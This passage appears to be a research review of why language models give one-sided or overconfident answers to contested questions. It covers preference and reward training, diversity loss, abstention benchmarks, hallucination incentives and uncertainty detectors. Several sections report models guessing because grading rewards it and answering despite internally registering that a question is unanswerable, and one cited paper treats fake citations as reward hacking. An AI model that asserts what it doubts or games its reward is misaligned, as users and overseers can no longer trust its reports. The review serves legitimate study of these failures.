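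The accident reading has fallen from about one answer in seven to one in seventy, although no new evidence counts against it. The example assumes that each reading corresponds to one response and that raters find all three equally good. If they thought the attack answer was better, the quality factor could make it the most likely answer again.

The power of 3 is only an illustration. To check that α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness score, and raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole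 response. The value of γ also depends on β, which each developer chooses.

In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more likely response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparisons did not hold correctness fixed, so some preferred responses may have been both more typical and better. Also, GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets.

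The formula favours the most typical response, which for some questions may be a balanced overview. It does not penalise an answer for containing several readings. When Pelevina and Mervaala entered a bare claim about Finland and NATO, the answers often gave arguments for and against it, while answers to their "how" questions supported the premise. If people usually answer a "how" question by explaining how, a preference for typical text would also make models more likely to do so.

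### A binary reward favours the top answer

Developers often use reinforcement learning with a binary reward for mathematics, programming and other subjects with checkable answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) defines this reward as 1 if the output matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Imagine a model that faces many questions like the burnt town, where the evidence supports three answers with probabilities of 0.47, 0.40 and 0.13 but an answer key records what really happened. If the model always names the leading answer, it earns 0.47 on average. If it names each answer in proportion to its probability, it earns

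0.47² + 0.40² + 0.13² ≈ 0.40

The model earns the most reward on average by always naming the most probable interpretation, because that answer has a 0.47 chance of being rewarded and the other two have smaller chances. Saying that the evidence doesn't settle the question earns nothing, so the model does better by guessing, as it would on many tests. Even if the model has estimated all three probabilities perfectly, reporting them doesn't increase its reward.

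*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that training can settle on one answer even when several earn the same reward. In a simplified model of training, the push each answer receives is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, each earn a reward of 1, and a wrong answer, with a probability of 0.2, earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets a push of 0.10 and the second gets 0.06. The first therefore pulls further ahead, and its next push is even larger relative to the second's.

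In a test on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, a standard training algorithm put most of its probability on one of them. Sinha and colleagues call such collapse inevitable, but their equation has an exception. If every possible answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. The imbalance grows only while training can still shift probability away from worse answers.

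Developers can also penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, as in preference training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with this penalty, the best strategy keeps some probability on every answer the earlier version could give. How much probability they keep depends on the size of the penalty. If the earlier version answered the burnt-town question in proportion to the evidence, a penalty weight of 0.1 would give earthquake 0.69, attack 0.30 and accident 0.01. With a weight of 0.01, earthquake would get more than 0.99, and few users would see the other answers.

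A model that has learned to repeat its top answer may still be able to list alternatives. Puri and colleagues used a binary reward to train a small model to give one diagnosis per patient. When they sampled it three times for each patient, about 62% of the diagnoses in a set were distinct. When they asked the same trained model for three diagnoses in one reply, 99% were distinct. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% when the model gave only one.

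### Which stage of training removes the variety?

To find out which of these pressures matters most, researchers need copies of a model from each stage of its training. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released such copies. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of them on 15 tasks in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* For each prompt, they collected 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

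The Think version of Olmo 3 writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero version skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

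| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both Think and Instruct, the largest drop in variety came before the models had learned from any preferences, so typicality bias in people's ratings can't explain most of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training examples instead. Think imitated the answers of only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider mix of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some of the lost variety.

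RL-Zero kept 93% of variety on average, whereas the binary-reward argument predicts that reinforcement learning should remove it. One explanation is that the argument describes the result of training for long enough on the questions being tested, and real training stops well short of that. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the reward applies most directly, reinforcement learning did reduce Instruct's variety, by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

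Other models show a different pattern. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor in Olmo 2 on story writing. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it more than preference training in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3% against 20.5%), but preference training reduced it more in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6% against 14.9%).

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked two open model families for random numbers and similar choices, using 100 different openings, from playful to formal. The numbers the base models chose most often changed with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly every opening led to the same pattern of choices, one that the base model had already shown under some opening. Later training stages mostly made the most common choices in that pattern more common. If interpretations behave like these choices,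 which nobody has shown, rewording a question would be a poor way to recover an interpretation that fine-tuning had suppressed.

Losing variety is not always bad, since some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring variety among the correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was among wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. Contested questions have no answer key, so researchers can't separate lost variety among correct answers from lost variety among wrong ones this way.

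One of Think's steepest losses of variety, 78%, was on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested and value-laden topics. Yet its repeated answers there still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected different viewpoints or just inconsistency.

Post-trained models can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, September 2026) compares a model's variety with that of the people it is supposed to represent. It measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion, or too much variety. In the burnt-town example, two answers drawn from the original probabilities match 40% of the time. After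 those probabilities are raised to the power of 3, two answers match 51% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.3.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models. On social survey questions, three of them started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, scored by the similarity between pairs of solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models gave more varied solutions than human programmers did. Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. Training on examples therefore doesn't inevitably cause collapse, although the finding doesn't cover preference training or reinforcement learning.

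Their remedy needs a good sample of the answers the model should imitate, and survey researchers have one. But for a disputed historical event, a sample of what people say would teach the model how popular each reading is, which may differ from how well the evidence supports it.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Training on questions that have answers might also teach a model to answer questions that don't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail, such as how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the user hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. A model passes if it abstains, which can mean saying "I don't know", asking for clarification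 or pointing out the uncertainty.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which they were made. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate, and they often invented the missing information. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse.

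The 24% figure does not isolate the effect of a binary reward, because both models learned to reason mainly by imitating written examples from other reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a second experiment, which followed Tülu 3, another open model, through each stage of post-training. They found that the model got worse at abstaining after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and they suggest that the clear-cut reward also affects how it handles uncertain questions.

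The models sometimes detected the problem and answered anyway, and their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes something similar: reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but do not state it.

Abstaining is also a different skill from comparing readings. A model could pass by saying "I don't know" about the burnt town without mentioning any causes. Models did best on questions with no known answer, the category closest to contested evidence, and some came close to a perfect score on one such dataset. They had much more trouble with questions with missing details. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

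### Raters mark down expressions of doubt

A model could present one reading as the most likely and still warn that the evidence is weak, but preference training may discourage the warning. During this training, a reward model, which is a program that learns to predict human ratings, scores the model's answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how people and reward models rate confident phrases, such as "I'm certain", and hedges, such as "I think". People preferred texts with hedges 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than texts with confident phrases.

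People showed no matching preference for confident phrases. The reward model in the study gave plain statements the highest average score, 4.03, compared with 0.82 for confident phrases. So the pressure is more towards plain statements than towards confident phrases. This fits the debate audits, where one-sided answers were common and the most confident tone was much rarer.

People show only a small preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People may also have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse, since a writer who is unsure is more often wrong.

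*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing answers whose correctness is known. Ideally, a reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. Every reward model in the study significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at recognising correct answers also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included a hedge. Training on such scores teaches a model to leave out caveats even when its answer is wrong.

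Training doesn't always push models toward one confident answer. In the Tülu 3 experiment, abstention improved on most kinds of unanswerable question during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined during reinforcement learning. The main exception was questions with missing details, on which abstention fell sharply during fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too few questions of that kind, and developers could add more without changing how anyone rates the answers.

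## Is a single confident answer a kind of hallucination?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, so an answer that omits every rival position without saying anything false is not one. But the two faults may share a cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep hallucinating because most tests give credit for lucky guesses but none for admitting doubt. Such tests also favor models that pick one reading of contested evidence.

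### How pre-training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues begin with ideal training text that contains no errors, and prove that a model will still learn to write some. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random picks from E, the set of plausible errors. A language model can act as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

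err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_judge is the share of test statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

Both kinds of misjudgement lead the model to write false statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model has a fair chance of writing it. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text, a calibrated model still gives about 10% of its probability to statements below the judge's threshold. Too few of those statements are valid to account for that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

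The two subtracted terms are usually small. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, which keeps |V|/|E| low. Pre-training reduces δ, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

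For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. A naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect to keep finding new ones. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. The full formula subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million.

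Country capitals appear often in training text, and models seldom get them wrong. But repetition doesn't explain every case. References to books and articles also tend to appear in several places, yet models often invent them. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that neural networks may simply store such references poorly.

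This account of pre-training fits contested evidence less well. A famous historical dispute fills thousands of pages, so few of its main arguments appear only once. A model may present only one side even when its training data included both many times. Lack of knowledge can't explain that omission the way it can explain an invented birthday.

### Tests that reward guessing

The proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that combined a database of answers with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training could bring a chatbot closer to this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Their argument resembles the one about binary rewards in training, except that tests also influence developers, who choose data and methods partly by their effect on test scores.

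Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score that response lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The 2026 version of their paper shows the effect on two OpenAI models, which answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The last column is calculated from the others and shows the average score if each wrong answer lost one point.

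| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it made almost four times as many errors.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues would state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

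p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t, so the model does best to answer only then.

In the burnt-town example, the leading reading, an earthquake, has a probability of 7/15, or about 0.47. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Naming the earthquake would score

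7/15 − (8/15 × 3) ≈ −1.13

on average, while abstaining would score 0. Under binary grading, naming the earthquake would have earned 0.47.

### Abstaining also discards the comparison

The penalty stops the model from asserting that an earthquake destroyed the town, but it doesn't reward any answer more useful than "I don't know." A reader who sees only that answer can't tell that an earthquake and an attack are almost equally likely, or that an accident is much less likely. A model that had worked out all three probabilities would get the same score of zero for it as a model with no information about the town.

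A partial answer could do better. "An earthquake or an attack" has a probability of 13/15, or 0.87, which is above the threshold, and it would score 0.47 on average if the grader accepted it. Kalai and colleagues leave room for such answers because they want a model to give the most useful response that meets the threshold, and they contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". But the partial answer doesn't show which of the two causes is more likely, and the grader needs to know the true cause to score it.

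Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do more than answer rightly, answer wrongly or say "I don't know". It can also hedge, leave out details or ask a question. They warn that stated probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." That probability is useless because it would be the same for nearly every date. The probabilities of 0.47, 0.40 and 0.13 for the burnt town are worth stating because they differ from one another.

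The experiment in the 2026 version has a similar limit. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its average score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

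If a model named causes of the fire in proportion to the evidence for each, two of its answers would match only 40% of the time. The consistency check would make it give a single cause in those cases and abstain in the other 60%, so readers would never see the causes compared.

Later work mostly refines when a model should abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate training rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026) encourages abstention without changing the model. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes that benchmarks report abstention rates and measure calibration, but considers such reform necessary but not sufficient. These proposals address hallucination more directly than one-sidedness. Kalai and colleagues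 acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may not do so in ordinary use.

### True but one-sided, balanced but false

An answer can fail by containing a falsehood, by hiding a live dispute, or both. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Every claim is true | A claim is false |
|---|---|---|
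| One position | Answering "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" only with the intellectual progress of the Carolingian period | Giving a researcher's dissertation a title it never had |
| Several positions | Setting that progress against the collapse of Roman institutions | Saying that an acronym has several meanings, then inventing one |

The question about the Middle Ages comes from a dataset of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, list both "yes" and "no" as valid answers to it. The Carolingian answer leaves out this dispute, though nothing it states is false.

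GPT-4o gave the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. Nobody disputes that title, so the answer didn't leave out a competing interpretation.

When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the acronym PGGB in November 2025, it replied that the letters can stand for different things depending on context. It then wrongly offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. A survey of historical interpretations would make a similar error if it described a school of thought to which no historian has ever belonged.

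A fact checker who verified each sentence separately would pass the Carolingian answer, and the DeepTRACE audit's rule, which tests for statements on both sides, would pass a survey of opinions that included an invented opponent. An evaluation of answers to contested questions therefore needs both checks.

A one-sided answer can also be false because it misdescribes the debate. "Historians agree that the Middle Ages were not a dark age" is false if historians disagree, even if the Middle Ages were not a dark age. Flatly asserting one reading of an open factual question also risks being wrong. Given the evidence in the burnt-town example, there is a 53% chance that "An earthquake destroyed the town" is false.

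The definition of error that Kalai and colleagues use excludes some misleading answers. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their analysis doesn't count this as an error because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake.

### Detectors confuse dispute with ignorance

Many hallucination detectors sample several answers from a model to the same question and measure how much they vary. A model that invents a birthday will probably invent a different one next time. Semantic entropy, a method Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording.

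*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) follows their procedure. The researchers sample five answers to a question, and a second model checks each pair to see whether each answer implies the other. If so, the two go into the same group. The score is

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Five answers with one meaning score 0, and the score rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

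*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example of the method working well. A small model answered a multiple-choice question with D, and its word-by-word probabilities indicated near-total certainty. But when sampled five times, it answered D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. That was above the study's threshold of 1.34 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

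The burnt town shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose the evidence leaves the question open, and a model names each cause in proportion to its support. Now suppose a letter in an archive proves that attackers burnt the town, but the model has never read it and answers in the same proportions. Semantic entropy is the same in both cases, although the evidence settles the question in the second. The table compares these and other cases, with semantic entropy calculated from the underlying probabilities.

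| What the model does | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Names each cause in proportion to the evidence | 1.43 |
| Answers the same way because it missed the letter | 1.43 |
| Favours the leading causes, after raising the probabilities to the power of 3 | 1.06 |
| Always names the earthquake | 0 |
| Always writes the same comparison of all three | 0 |

The first two rows have the same score, although the first model has all the available information and the second lacks a decisive fact. If the 1.34-bit threshold applied here, it would flag both but not the third model, whose narrower range of answers reflects no new evidence. The last two rows also have the same score, so semantic entropy can't distinguish a one-sided answer from a comparison when the model gives either one consistently.

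Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models often give the popular wrong answer to these questions with confidence. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

*Why Don't You Know?*, from April 2026, found that two kinds of uncertainty distort the scores in opposite directions. When a question had several acceptable answers, the detectors tended to overestimate how unsure the model was. If a model divides its probability evenly among N good answers, each has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty of log N, so every extra good answer makes the model look more ignorant.

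When the researchers removed the context that made a question clear, the models usually chose one interpretation and kept to it. They almost never asked what the user meant. Because their answers were consistent, their uncertainty was misleadingly low, even lower than on clear questions they had answered wrongly.

Semantic entropy's score for ranking good answers above bad ones fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions, and to 0.429 on questions with several acceptable answers. But for one of the five models, 7 of the 16 methods did slightly better on questions with several acceptable answers. The study covers only factual questions in English and didn't test contested evidence. Its results suggest that a detector would overestimate a model's ignorance if the model gave different readings of a dispute, and would miss the dispute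 if the model always gave the same reading.

According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues have proved that detectors based on the consistency of answers are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when the question itself leaves no uncertainty. In a June 2026 study, Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to fix the detectors by giving them information about which questions were ambiguous.

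They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones. When the system was unsure which kind of question it had, it blended the two predictions:

c = (1 − a) × E_u + a × E_a

Here, a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous, and E_u and E_a are the predictions for unambiguous and ambiguous questions. The ambiguity information improved error prediction by more than 10 points for some uncertainty measures, on a scale where 100 is perfect. High uncertainty was a good sign of error on unambiguous questions but a weak sign on ambiguous ones.

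Their dataset of conflicting evidence is closest to the subject here, but it has only 234 training questions. For one of the models they tested, semantic entropy did no better than chance at identifying which of these questions were ambiguous. Their scoring also accepts an answer that matches any valid one, so a model gets full credit for saying only "yes" or only "no" to the question about the Middle Ages. Better error prediction on such questions therefore makes it easier to catch wrong answers but not one-sided ones.

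Comparing different models may help to distinguish a real dispute over the evidence from one model's ignorance of it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines variation within one model's answers with disagreement between models. If other models had been trained on the letter about the burnt town, their answers would reveal that the first model lacked it. The method is less useful if all the models learned from similar text, because the letter may be missing from all of their training data.

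Once a detector has found an ambiguous question, the system can ask the user to clarify it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Ambiguity* on medical questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which leaves out details that affect the answer. Asking for those details first improved accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four models. When the evidence is contested, however, the user usually has no missing detail to supply.

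### How the two faults are connected

The evidence best supports the view that hallucinations and one-sided answers share an incentive, since binary grading rewards neither admitting ignorance nor comparing interpretations. But this incentive can't be the only cause of one-sided answers, because most of Olmo 3's loss of variety came before it was rewarded for correct answers.

The size of the incentive's effect is uncertain even for hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real material with unanswerable ones. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest answer differs between the two.

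Training a model hard against inventing positions might also make it omit real ones. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These proofs concern idealised languages and apply here only by analogy. To learn whether the trade-off occurs in practice, researchers would need to measure how often the same chatbot invents and omits positions before and after such training.

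## Do models keep several readings in mind internally?

A chatbot that always attributes the burnt town to the earthquake may never have represented the attack as a possible cause, or it may have represented both causes and given only one. Its answers look the same either way, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the model before it answers. They have made the most progress with sentences whose grammar is briefly ambiguous, because linguists know which readings such a sentence allows and which word resolves the ambiguity.

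### Half-finished sentences

"The scientist proved the theory" can continue with "through two experiments", which makes the theory what the scientist proved, or with "was correct", which makes the theory the subject of a new clause. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, gave such fragments to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and to an LSTM, an older kind of network. They sampled 100 completions of each fragment and used a parsing program to sort them by the reading they implied.

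Both models usually treated the noun as the object, but some of their completions followed the other reading, in proportions that varied by sentence. When the fragment included a word that ruled out the object reading, such as "that" before "the theory", nearly all the completions followed the other reading. Aina and Linzen conclude that the models can track several analyses at once.

Another type of sentence gave a weaker result. In "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left or the start of the next clause, as in "the party went on for another hour". Only 3% to 4% of completions followed the second reading. Adding a comma after "left" raised the share to nearly 100%, so the models were able to produce that reading.

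Sampling shows what a model is likely to write, but not how it produces that text. In principle, a program that stored only statistics about which words follow which could produce the same mix of completions without representing either reading.

### Switching a reading on and off

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) examines the internal states of two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. A single number in a model's internal state usually helps represent many unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller therefore used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the state as a combination of a few "features", each tending to have one recognisable meaning. For example, one feature in Pythia was active mainly on the objects of verbs, and another mainly on the subjects of embedded clauses.

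To find the features that mattered, they compared the probabilities of two possible next words. After the fragment "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the one in which the bill begins a new clause. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the gap between the two probabilities:

estimated effect = a × ∂m/∂a

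Here m is the gap, a is the feature's activity, and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the gap changes with that activity. The researchers averaged the rate over several levels of activity to make the estimate more accurate. Sixty-five features remained for sentences like the one about the bill and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", and they worked out by hand what each one responded to. Many responded only to a particular word, such as "the", and some had no clear meaning.

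Next, they changed the features and watched the output. At the word "bill", they switched off the object features, turned up the subject features, and adjusted the features that mark the end of a clause. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma, the reverse of its usual ranking. The opposite change reversed its ranking on the guitarist sentences, while changing the same number of random features did nothing. The features therefore help determine which reading the model follows.

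When the researchers did not intervene on the model, more than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time. A separate program, trained to recover grammatical structure from the model's internal states, also gave moderate probability to both readings at every layer except the last, where the program worked poorly. These results are much better evidence of parallel readings than a mix of sampled completions.

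The selected features scored 0.20 on one sentence type and 3.48 on the other. A score of 1 would mean that they fully account for Pythia's preference, so important features were missing. Pythia has also had none of the post-training that narrows chatbots' answers.

Hanna and Mueller then asked Gemma yes-or-no questions that depended on reading the completed sentences correctly. It got 83% right on one type and 71% on the other. But the features behind those answers barely overlapped with the features that had represented the two readings while Gemma was predicting the next word, and altering the reading features made little difference to the answers. The most influential features simply favoured "Yes" or "No", and some responded to phrases such as "Of course".

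Hanna and Mueller therefore distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. A model represents an ambiguity if it holds both readings. To recognise the ambiguity, it also needs a mechanism that detects that the readings exclude each other, or that selects between them, and the researchers say it remains unclear whether models have such a mechanism. A listener who gets a pun has recognised an ambiguity. In the case of the burnt town, a model with "attack" and "earthquake" active together would represent the ambiguity, and it would recognise it if it also treated them as rival explanations of the same ash.

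### Do models keep more readings open than people?

People slow down when a sentence's structure isn't what they expected. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", "fed" means "who was fed". Readers take over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than when the sentence includes "who was". GPT-2's predictions imply a delay of about 8 milliseconds. The difference may arise because models keep the unlikely reading open, while people drop it.

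Dropping a reading matters because the probability of the next word is an average over the readings still open:

P(word) = Σ P(word | reading) × P(reading)

Suppose the favoured reading has a probability of 0.9 and the other has a probability of 0.1. If the probability of "was" is 0.001 under the favoured reading and 0.3 under the other, its overall probability is about 0.031. Surprisal, the standard measure of how unexpected a word is, equals log₂(1/P), where P is the word's probability, so here it is about 5 bits. Without the second reading, the probability of "was" would fall to 0.001 and its surprisal would double to about 10 bits.

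Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (*Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, 2026) tested this explanation on networks that build explicit grammatical parses, so they could set a cap of anywhere from 1 to 1,000 parses. Lower caps generally made the unexpected turn more surprising, with the largest effects at caps of about 2 to 10. With a cap of 1, the parses were poor throughout. The predicted delays fell far short of human ones, even when the researchers removed every parse that fitted the correct reading.

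A difference in the number of open readings therefore can't explain the gap by itself. The study did not count how many readings people or chatbots keep open, so nobody yet knows which keep more. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people go back and reanalyse the sentence. Hanna and Mueller had looked for reanalysis in Gemma and found none of the new grammatical features it would require.

The formula also shows why the probabilities a model assigns to continuations are weak evidence that it compares readings. Each probability is a sum over the readings, so many different sets of readings and weights would give "was" the same probability of 0.031.

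### Twenty questions

A dispute over evidence can last for a whole conversation, much longer than the few words a grammatical ambiguity usually lasts. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Nature*, 2023) argues that a model can go through a conversation without settling on an answer. Its example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions.

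In a game of 20 questions, the person answering picks an object and sticks to it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot in that role doesn't pick one. It generates each reply to fit its earlier replies, so every object consistent with them remains possible. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The researchers call this a superposition, meaning a distribution over possibilities, but they decline to say whether the model represents these possibilities internally.

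Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the argument experimentally in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Models chose a secret word for Hangman, or played a patient with a hidden condition for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate consistent with all the answers so far. Without access to their earlier reasoning, four open models confirmed their own secret and no other candidate in 2% to 26% of games. In other games they confirmed several incompatible secrets or denied them all.

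Consistency rose a great deal when the system made the model rewrite private notes at every turn, to between 76% and 100% on Hangman and between 18% and 96% on diagnosis. Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot keep to a secret that the conversation leaves open, because its reply must be the same whichever secret it is supposed to have. The experiment is stronger evidence than the proof, which doesn't rule out a model that picks the same word whenever someone asks it to play, since the request itself would then fix the secret.

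Models may not keep track of all the remaining possibilities either. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes five games played in November 2026, in which ChatGPT Voice had to choose a five-digit number and score guesses. It contradicted itself in every game. In one, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but it rejected that guess. A system that had kept track of every number consistent with its answers would have accepted it.

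Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that never chooses a number but always gives an answer consistent with its earlier ones. Guessers needed 5.92 attempts on average, the same as against an honest host. Consistent answers alone therefore cannot show whether a system has made a choice.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game. After each turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which of ten candidates it had chosen. In nearly every dialogue the model changed its target at least once, and GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns. These results are based on the models' reports, not on readings of their internal states.

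A single word can change a model's answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers from each word onward and found points where choosing a different word led to a different outcome.

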